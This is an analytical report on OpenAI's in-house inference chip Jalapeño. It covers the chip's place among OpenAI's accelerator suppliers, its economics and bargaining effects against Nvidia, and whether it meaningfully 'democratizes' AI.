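In an unusually generous deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in portions that depend on OpenAI's deployments and AMD's share price. The last portion requires a share price of $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD agreed to this eight months before OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, so OpenAI could already get very favorable terms from a company that wanted to take business from Nvidia. Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI when OpenAI committed to using Amazon's Trainium chips.

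The plan to buy Google's TPUs is the least certain. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* and the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) each attribute it to one unnamed person, possibly the same one. Neither gives a size or a price, and OpenAI and Google declined to comment to Bloomberg.

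*OpenAI's accelerator supply, as of early December 2026*

| Supplier | Announced or reported | Size | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August 2026 | About 12 GW through 2030, possibly 16 GW | A mix of existing and planned commitments |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW, with the first 1 GW due to start in the second half of 2026 | Signed agreement, with share rights that depend on deployment |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 MW through 2028 | Signed agreement, reportedly worth over $10 billion |
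| Amazon (Trainium) | February 2026 | About 2 GW from 2027 | Commitment announced with Amazon's investment |
| Google (TPUs) | October 2026 | Unknown | Reported plan only |
| OpenAI and Broadcom (Jalapeño and successors) | October 2025 | 10 GW by the end of 2029, with a reported first phase of 1.3 GW | Target, with no disclosed binding order for the full amount |

If every supplier except Google delivered the amount in the table, OpenAI would have 30.75 gigawatts, with 39 percent from Nvidia and 33 percent from OpenAI's own chips. If Jalapeño stopped after its first phase, its share would be 6 percent and Nvidia's would be 54 percent. These figures are rough because the agreements run to different dates and may not all count power in the same way. Even so, OpenAI's own chips would be about as important as Nvidia's only if nearly all of the 10-gigawatt plan succeeded.

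### Replacing GPUs or adding to them

Whether a Jalapeño chip replaces a GPU or adds to OpenAI's fleet depends on what OpenAI is short of.

When power is scarce, each megawatt OpenAI uses for Jalapeño is unavailable for Nvidia systems. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems at the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the first phase of Jalapeño would cost Nvidia $46 billion to $61 billion in sales if every chip replaced Nvidia hardware.

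So far, there is no sign that OpenAI plans to buy less from Nvidia. Their letter of intent, signed three weeks before OpenAI announced its deal with Broadcom, called for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Ten months after the Broadcom announcement, the planned total was 12 gigawatts. OpenAI might have planned to buy even more without its own chip.

When chips are scarce and power is available, Jalapeño adds to the chips OpenAI gets from Nvidia, because Broadcom's orders at TSMC are separate from Nvidia's. Each Jalapeño chip is then worth what its extra output can earn, which may be far more than it saves compared with a GPU. Richard Ho described Jalapeño as part of a larger supply when he told Axios, "We're going to need a lot of compute," and listed it alongside Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD.

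SemiAnalysis thinks power is the tighter limit now. In that case, Jalapeño increases OpenAI's output only if it produces more tokens per megawatt than the GPUs that would otherwise have used the electricity.

Cerebras could lose business to Jalapeño before Nvidia does. In February, OpenAI began serving GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens per second. The Next Web reports that OpenAI ran workloads for the same model on its first Jalapeño samples. By August, Shan and colleagues had seen it produce a token every 1.2 milliseconds, or about 830 per second. That is a little slower than on Cerebras but probably fast enough for many of the same customers.

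### Mark-ups and hold-up

OpenAI also wants to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. When a company treats its supplier's margin as a cost and adds its own on top, economists call the result double marginalisation. The final price rises, customers buy less, and the two companies together can earn less than a single combined company would.

Suppose, for example, that OpenAI could give away 100 units of a service and that each dollar it charges reduces sales by one unit. The chips needed for each unit cost $20 to make, and OpenAI has no other costs and no competitors. Its most profitable price is halfway between $100 and what it pays for the chips for each unit. A chipmaker that also has no competitors would maximise its own profit by charging OpenAI $60 for those chips.

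*Worked example: the effect of a supplier's margin, using assumed figures*

| Source of the chips | OpenAI pays per unit | Users pay per unit | Units sold | Supplier's profit | OpenAI's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker with no competitors | $60 | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 |
| Design partner with a $10 margin | $30 | $65 | 35 | $350 | $1,225 |
| No outside margin | $20 | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,600 |

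Jalapeño belongs in the middle row, because OpenAI still pays Broadcom. The actual benefit is smaller than in the example, because competitors limit OpenAI's margin whichever chip it uses, and a buyer of its size can negotiate volume discounts that reduce the double mark-up.

A supplier can also raise its price after a customer has made investments that only work with its product, which economists call hold-up. OpenAI has spent years writing kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, and the Ohio deal would also commit it to paying rent for 20 years on a site that takes only Nvidia's equipment. When the first systems wear out or become outdated, OpenAI would have to buy replacements from Nvidia or leave the space idle. The companies have not published how they will price those upgrades.

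Nvidia has some reason to show restraint, because it guaranteed the lease and would lose money if OpenAI couldn't pay. Jalapeño also gives OpenAI some protection. Jalapeño can't be installed in the Ohio buildings, but OpenAI could send more of its inference to other sites if Nvidia asked too much.

### What an alternative does to the price

An alternative can lower the price of a GPU even if it is no better. Hock Tan told Reuters in June that Jalapeño was as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or Google's TPUs, according to The Standard. Parity is enough for bargaining, because OpenAI has no reason to pay more for a GPU than it would cost to do the same work another way:

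highest acceptable GPU price = lifetime cost of the custom chips that could do its work − cost of housing and running the GPU

Suppose, using invented prices, that two custom chips can do the work of one GPU. Each custom chip costs $25,000 to buy and $10,000 to house and power over its life, while the GPU costs $20,000 to house and power. The most OpenAI should pay for the GPU is 2 × $35,000 − $20,000, or $50,000. If moving the work to custom chips cost $5,000 per GPU replaced, that limit would rise to $55,000. Even without the moving cost, it would rise to $67,500 if poor software forced OpenAI to use 2.5 custom chips instead of two. Unfinished software therefore weakens OpenAI's negotiating position as well as its service.

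Whether Nvidia would cut its price also depends on how many of its own chips OpenAI can get. Suppose Nvidia charges $60,000 for a GPU that costs $15,000 to make, and OpenAI wants 100,000 of them. If OpenAI can move only a tenth of that order to its own chip, Nvidia makes a profit of $4.05 billion by keeping its price and losing 10,000 sales. It would make only $3.5 billion by cutting the price to $50,000 and keeping the whole order. Cutting the price becomes more profitable once OpenAI can move more than about 22 percent of the order.

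Jalapeño's first phase equals about 11 percent of the 12 gigawatts that OpenAI expects to get from Nvidia. On these assumptions, it is too small by itself to force a general price cut. The 10-gigawatt plan is easily large enough, provided Nvidia believes that OpenAI can carry it out. The financing trouble with the first phase has probably made the plan less credible.

OpenAI can also threaten to buy more from AMD, Amazon or Google, so Jalapeño is only one source of its bargaining power. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that the availability of TPUs had already saved OpenAI about 30 percent on its Nvidia computing, before it had deployed any. SemiAnalysis also thought that Nvidia preferred investing in AI companies to cutting its prices, because price cuts would reduce its profit margin. If so, OpenAI lost part of the benefit when Nvidia's proposed $100 billion investment became $30 billion,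 although the Ohio guarantee may have made up for some of it.

Designing Jalapeño has taught OpenAI roughly what an advanced accelerator costs to make, an advantage it doesn't get from using other suppliers' chips. Anthropic may want the same advantage. It already uses TPUs and Trainium, but according to Axios, it confirmed in August that it was looking into designing its own chips.

OpenAI and Nvidia do not publish the prices OpenAI pays, so outsiders can't tell whether Jalapeño has lowered them.

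### When the programme pays for itself

A chip programme has a large fixed cost, which OpenAI has to recover through savings on each chip it uses:

chips needed to break even = cost of the programme ÷ saving per chip

OpenAI has not said how much it spent developing Jalapeño. If the programme cost $1 billion and each chip saved $10,000 over its life, OpenAI would need to use 100,000 chips to recover that cost. At 1.25 kilowatts each, they would draw 125 megawatts, excluding cooling.

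*Worked example: break-even points under different assumptions*

| Programme cost | Saving per chip | Chips needed | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10,000 | 100,000 | 125 MW |
| $1 billion | $5,000 | 200,000 | 250 MW |
| $3 billion | $10,000 | 300,000 | 375 MW |
| $3 billion | $5,000 | 600,000 | 750 MW |
| $3 billion | $2,000 | 1.5 million | 1.9 GW |

OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts (about 80,000 chips) would fall short in every row. The 300 megawatts it is discussing with SB Energy would be enough for a $1 billion programme, even at the lower saving. The 1.3-gigawatt first phase would cover every case except the last.

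These figures don't account for the delay between spending and savings. OpenAI spent most of the design money before 2027, when most of the chips are due, and a company that borrows at high interest rates should value savings in 2029 at much less than the same amount today. OpenAI also has to pay for a new design with each generation. It is already deep into developing the second, according to Axios. If that chip replaces Jalapeño quickly, OpenAI will spread Jalapeño's design cost over fewer chips.

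### Cost per token against Rubin

The saving per chip is the hardest number to estimate. It is the cost of doing the chip's work on Nvidia's hardware minus the cost of doing it on Jalapeño. In August, Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar of total cost. Taken literally, that puts the saving close to zero, and without a saving the programme would never break even.

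Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño to improve, partly because its results, unlike Rubin's, did not use speculative decoding. They say the technique cuts the cost per token roughly three- to fivefold. They also expect the software for both chips to get faster.

A threefold reduction may be too optimistic for a busy system. Checking the drafted tokens takes extra arithmetic, and a chip serving hundreds of users has little spare capacity for it. In OpenAI's own comparison, a form of the technique raised the peak throughput of Nvidia's GB300 by only about 10 percent.

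The difference strongly affects the break-even point. Assume buying, housing and running a Jalapeño chip costs $40,000 over its life, and it currently matches Rubin exactly. If speculative decoding made Jalapeño 10 percent more productive, the same work on Rubin would cost $44,000. OpenAI would save $4,000 per chip and need 250,000 chips to recover $1 billion. If speculative decoding made Jalapeño three times as productive, OpenAI would save $80,000 per chip and need 12,500 chips.

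Nvidia can shrink the saving too. A $40,000 chip saves OpenAI $10,000 only if it replaces Nvidia hardware that would have cost $50,000. If Nvidia lowered the cost per token of its hardware by 20 percent, through a better product or a lower price, the saving would disappear.

But OpenAI would then pay less for all the Nvidia hardware it still buys. A 1 percent discount on $600 billion of purchases would be worth $6 billion, several times the programme costs assumed here. Jalapeño could therefore pay for itself by lowering GPU prices, even if running work on it never cost less than on a GPU. OpenAI would get that return only if Jalapeño caused the discount, and only on purchases whose price Nvidia hadn't already fixed.

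### Nvidia's answer

A few weeks before Jalapeño's launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the Computex trade show that it makes no sense to choose the wrong architecture just because its chips cost less. "If you have 1 gigawatt of power, then throughput per watt is revenue," he said, according to Shan and colleagues. The argument is sound for a company short of electricity, but it is a reason to buy whichever chip produces more tokens per watt, and in August that appeared to be Jalapeño.

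Nvidia's pace is a better reason for doubt. It releases a new generation of data-centre chips or a major upgrade about once a year, and has planned Rubin Ultra for 2027, when OpenAI expects to make most of its first Jalapeño chips. OpenAI will need to keep up for several generations to preserve its bargaining power, since Nvidia has little reason to fear a chip that is two years behind. OpenAI has made a good start, with a third generation in development before the first has entered regular service.

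Nvidia's software protects it less from OpenAI than from most customers. OpenAI has its own kernel engineers, its own programming language and unlimited use of Codex, while thousands of smaller companies still depend on software that other people wrote for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Shan and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they write that the "CUDA moat", the advantage Nvidia gets from this platform, is "potentially dead" because OpenAI could get new models running on Jalapeño so fast. TechInsights also points out that Jalapeño doesn't compete directly with Nvidia, because OpenAI keeps it for itself and uses it only for inference.

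Nvidia now also presents CUDA as a financial advantage, arguing that another tenant could use the machines in Ohio if OpenAI left. Jalapeño has no outside users, so a company that depends on borrowed money may have to buy Nvidia's hardware even when its own chip would be cheaper to run.

### Shared shortages and the new reliance on Broadcom

Jalapeño gives OpenAI a second chip design, but OpenAI still relies on the same sources as Nvidia for the most difficult parts. Jalapeño competes with Nvidia's Rubin for TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity and for HBM4 memory. Nvidia is also a much bigger customer. Its commitments to buy memory have reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, almost nine times the $18 billion reported for the whole first phase of Jalapeño. Memory makers therefore have good reason to supply Nvidia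 first in a shortage.

OpenAI also now relies on Broadcom, whose chief executive, Hock Tan, told Axios at the launch that a company that wants to lead in AI "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU". Tan was selling an alternative, but his reasoning also applies to relying on an outside design partner. Broadcom knows how long OpenAI would need to move its physical design elsewhere, so it could ask for a higher margin on the second or third generation of the chip.

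Buying TPUs might not reduce that risk much, because some of what OpenAI paid Google for them could go to Broadcom. The Next Web calls Broadcom the "kingmaker" among custom-chip suppliers because it also works with Google and Anthropic.

OpenAI is still in a stronger position with Broadcom as a supplier than it would be relying on Nvidia alone. It owns Jalapeño's architecture and could take a later generation to another partner, as Google did when it brought in MediaTek. It couldn't do that with Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia owns the designs. And as long as OpenAI uses both suppliers, each risks losing business to the other.

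### Whether OpenAI will build a training chip

OpenAI has not announced a training chip. It told Axios in June that it was considering using its own chips for training, and Ho said, "we will try to maximize our architecture in different dimensions." Axios's August report on the second and third generations doesn't say that either will be able to train models.

Training would need a considerably different chip. After running text through the model, a training system works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. Many of these changes are tiny, and 4-bit numbers, Jalapeño's fastest format, are usually too coarse to represent them. All the chips in a training run must also combine their results. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, while Jalapeño's largest single network has 2,048 chips, so matching that number would require joining about 49 networks. OpenAI's agreement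 with Broadcom includes Ethernet equipment for connections on that scale.

Other companies have had mixed results building chips that handle training as well as inference. Google added training with its second TPU, while Meta cancelled Olympus, its planned chip for both. OpenAI's first chip is stronger than Meta's was, but a training chip would compete with Nvidia where its lead is hardest to challenge.

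OpenAI could also use Jalapeño for part of training without redesigning the chip. Generating the practice answers for reinforcement learning is inference, so Jalapeño could do that while GPUs adjusted the model's parameters. The two kinds of chip would have to compute nearly the same probability for each token, because small differences in their arithmetic can make this sort of training unstable. If OpenAI solved that problem, it would need fewer GPUs for each training run, but still some.

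Other suppliers could reduce OpenAI's need for Nvidia in training sooner. AMD's GPUs, Trainium and Google's TPU 8t can all train models. OpenAI has built its largest models on Nvidia's hardware, so adapting its training software would be a serious job, but it wouldn't have to design a chip first. If it trained on TPUs, it would depend on Google, a competitor, for part of its research.

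## Whether the chip helps democratize AI

OpenAI presented Jalapeño as a benefit to the public as well as to its own finances. In its June announcement, it defined "democratizing AI" as making advanced models "available, dependable, and affordable enough" for wider everyday use.

### Who said it

A headline linked the phrase to Sam Altman, but the announcement is unsigned and includes quotes from Greg Brockman, Richard Ho and Hock Tan, not Altman. Brockman came closest to the phrase when he said that designing more of the stack would help "keep pushing advanced AI toward broader access".

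Altman's remarks about the chip have been about speed and cost. In October 2025 he said that optimising the whole stack would lead to "faster models, cheaper models" (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring*). When the first results came out in August, he posted "we made a chip and it is fast" (Free Press Journal, *We Made A Chip And It Is Fast*).

Altman has argued since at least 2024 that wide access to AI depends on abundant computing. That year he wrote that without enough infrastructure AI would become "mostly a tool for rich people", according to Fortune (2024). A year later, he suggested on his blog that with 10 gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that a world short of computing would have to choose between them. In March 2026 he said OpenAI wanted to "flood the world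 with intelligence", according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Altman's definition of democratization is broader than the one in the chip announcement. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI would resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He said this meant giving everyone access and making key decisions about AI through democratic processes. He put vertical integration under a separate principle, universal prosperity, as a way to lower costs. OpenAI (2026) repeated the principle about power in its policy agenda on 3 June. Three weeks later, its definition in the Jalapeño announcement included access but not democratic decision-making.

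### Four meanings of the word

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term. Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use, for example by lowering its price. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build it. The other two are sharing the profits widely, for instance through taxes or donations, and sharing influence over how companies and governments develop, use and regulate AI.

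OpenAI's definition covers only use. Jalapeño might help slightly with development, because OpenAI says the chip could make it cheaper to build products on its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. But developers who use the API can't inspect or change the models. OpenAI has no profits to share yet, and the chip gives nobody outside the company a say in its decisions.

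Many researchers use "democratize" in the same narrow way. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that the main goals in papers that discuss democratizing the technology were wider access and use. It also found that 59 percent of the papers didn't explain what would cause democratization and 75 percent didn't state a goal. OpenAI is clearer than most of these papers because it names both a cause (cheaper, faster inference) and a goal (everyday use).

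Seger and colleagues recommend a plainer term, such as "broad accessibility", when a speaker means only that more people can use something. They point out that the public might not want everyone to have every AI tool. Few people need a system for discovering drugs, for example, and someone could use it to find new toxins. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues go further in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), arguing that democratizing AI effectively requires democratic governance. "Broad accessibility" describes what Jalapeño could offer more fairly than "democratization" does.

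### From cheaper tokens to wider use

Jalapeño can widen access only if it lowers OpenAI's cost per token, OpenAI passes on the saving through lower prices or higher usage limits, and people respond by using AI more. The chip had barely been deployed by early December, so its effect on OpenAI's costs isn't visible yet. OpenAI has changed its prices several times since June without the chip.

OpenAI announced prices for its GPT-5.6 models two days after the chip launch (Willison, 2026). On 30 July, it cut the price of Luna, the cheapest, by 80 percent and that of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20 percent (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). It released the GPT-6 models in September, starting with Astra and adding the cheaper ones on the 22nd (Yotta Labs, 2026).

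*Worked example: the cost of 1,000 API requests, each with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, at OpenAI's standard rates*

| Date in 2026 | Cheapest model | Most capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna: $16 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $80 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna: $3.20 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $80 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna: $1.50 | GPT-6 Astra: $150 |

OpenAI attributed the July cuts to better software. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped optimise the serving software, reducing the cost of serving models by 20 percent. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model had found ways to keep GPUs from sitting idle. To save as much with hardware alone, OpenAI would have to move 40 percent of its inference spending to a chip that halved the cost.

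A 20 percent saving could pay for Terra's price cut but not for Luna's. Friar also reported a gain of more than 15 percent from better speculative decoding. Even if that came on top of the 20 percent, costs would have fallen by only about 30 percent. OpenAI may have found other savings on Luna or accepted a smaller margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) says that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Competition may therefore have mattered as much as efficiency.

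Meanwhile, the most capable model became more expensive. OpenAI says Astra completes tasks with fewer tokens and retries, but with the table's mix of tokens, it would have to use 47 percent fewer tokens to cost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol did in June. The most capable model went from costing five times as much as the cheapest in June to 100 times as much in September.

OpenAI promised affordable "advanced models", so whether the chip helps democratize AI depends on which models count as advanced. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode*, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier and cut the cost of a task from a dollar to about 6 cents. Customers can now get AI as good as last year's best very cheaply, but they pay more per token for this year's best.

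API prices matter less to people who use ChatGPT directly. The July cuts let subscribers to ChatGPT Work and Codex complete more tasks before using up their quotas, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna Pricing by 80%, Terra by 20%* (2026). For people on the free plan, better access means more messages, a better model or fewer failures at busy times. Jalapeño could help with all of these by adding capacity, even if prices stayed the same. OpenAI does not appear to have linked any change in its free limits to the chip.

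AI use can grow without reaching more people. Friar wrote in July that OpenAI's models had more than a billion active users, and that people send about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up. Inside OpenAI, agents working through Codex produced 99.8 percent of weekly output tokens. If customers adopt agents as heavily as OpenAI has, much of the capacity Jalapeño adds could go to people who already use AI a great deal.

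OpenAI may also keep some of the savings, and its large losses give it a strong reason to do so. In August, OpenAI wrote that Jalapeño could improve its "operating leverage" by letting revenue grow faster than the cost of serving customers.

If OpenAI cuts prices after deploying Jalapeño widely, the chip may not be the reason. Altman estimated in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. A price cut would be better evidence of the chip's effect if OpenAI credited it to Jalapeño and companies using Nvidia's chips couldn't match it.

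### The Jevons paradox and electricity

Friar expects people to use much more AI as it gets cheaper, which she calls the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper steam power had so many new uses. Friar gives the example of a company that could afford to review every contract or provide a tailored analysis for every customer.

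Her examples show only that people buy more AI when it gets cheaper. Jevons made the stronger claim that use can grow enough to increase consumption of the resource itself, which for AI includes electricity:

new electricity use ÷ old electricity use = growth in tokens ÷ growth in tokens per joule

In the August tests, Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt of rated power as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Suppose OpenAI replaced Blackwell chips with Jalapeño and got the same improvement in practice. Electricity use would then fall by 13 to 32 percent if customers used 30 percent more tokens, but rise by 58 to 100 percent if they used three times as many. Friar doesn't estimate how much use will grow, but if she is right about Jevons, OpenAI will need more electricity as its chips become more efficient.

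In the short term, the supply of power matters more than the paradox. OpenAI is short of data-centre power, as SemiAnalysis reported, so it will probably use every megawatt it can get, whichever chips it installs. Over several years, though, earning more from each megawatt would justify building more data centres.

OpenAI's leaders expect to build more. Altman wrote in September 2025 that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, or 52 gigawatts a year. Bass and Ghaffary report that Brockman called the 10 gigawatts planned with Broadcom "a drop in the bucket".

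People who live near data centres may pay for some of this growth. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* blames AI companies for soaring energy costs, though it notes that they have begun agreeing to cover them. Altman has acknowledged that data centres are being blamed for higher electricity prices, but he didn't say whether the blame is fair. OpenAI has promised to pay the energy costs of its Georgia project. Where a developer makes no such promise, residents could pay for cheaper AI through their electricity bills even if they don't use it.

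### Whether owning the stack concentrates power

Altman warned in April that "a small handful of companies" could control superintelligence, and said it would be better to decentralise that power among people. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he emphasised access and did not propose competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain a central provider and still describe itself as decentralising power. At the March summit, Altman had imagined people buying intelligence "from us on a meter", according to Gizmodo. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* (2026) cites analysts who think metered AI could widen access but might concentrate power among the richest providers.

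Jalapeño adds to this concern because OpenAI keeps the chip for itself. If it became much cheaper to run than anything on the market, OpenAI could charge its users less, but it could also undercut rivals that couldn't buy the same hardware. If some of those rivals left the market, OpenAI would have less reason to keep prices low. The risk of concentration therefore grows as the chip makes AI more affordable. For now the risk is small, since Jalapeño's cost per token is about the same as that of Nvidia's Rubin, which other companies can buy.

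More competition would help lower prices but might not lead to better decisions. Seger and colleagues describe a worry that individual companies have unchecked control over AI and that fierce competition between them encourages recklessness.

OpenAI's defenders can answer that Nvidia has far more power over AI hardware, and that Jalapeño gives Nvidia another competitor. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI's own accelerators would add to a "broader ecosystem of partners" building capacity, according to OpenAI. But if OpenAI wins a discount from Nvidia, other buyers may not get it. Universities and startups also can't buy Jalapeño, though they can rent Google's TPUs.

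Jalapeño also runs open-weight models well, including two from Chinese companies. Anyone can download and modify such models, so a cheap way to run them would help more people develop AI as well as use it. So far, though, OpenAI has run them on Jalapeño mainly to test the chip. OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b probably does more to widen participation, because people can run it on hardware they can buy.

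The project's most promising benefit to people outside OpenAI is what other chipmakers can learn from it. OpenAI argued in June that AI-assisted chip design could make computing cheaper "across the industry". Its models have already improved circuits for AMD, which sells its GPUs to any buyer. Smaller AI companies could benefit without dealing with OpenAI, provided AMD passes on some of the gain. But OpenAI still chooses which suppliers to help, and its rights to buy AMD shares give it a financial interest in AMD's success.

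Sharing designs would not give the public a say in how OpenAI divides its computing power between research and products. Ovadya and colleagues cite Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as early attempts to involve the public in companies' decisions about AI. OpenAI could use a similar process to help decide how much of Jalapeño's capacity goes to free users.
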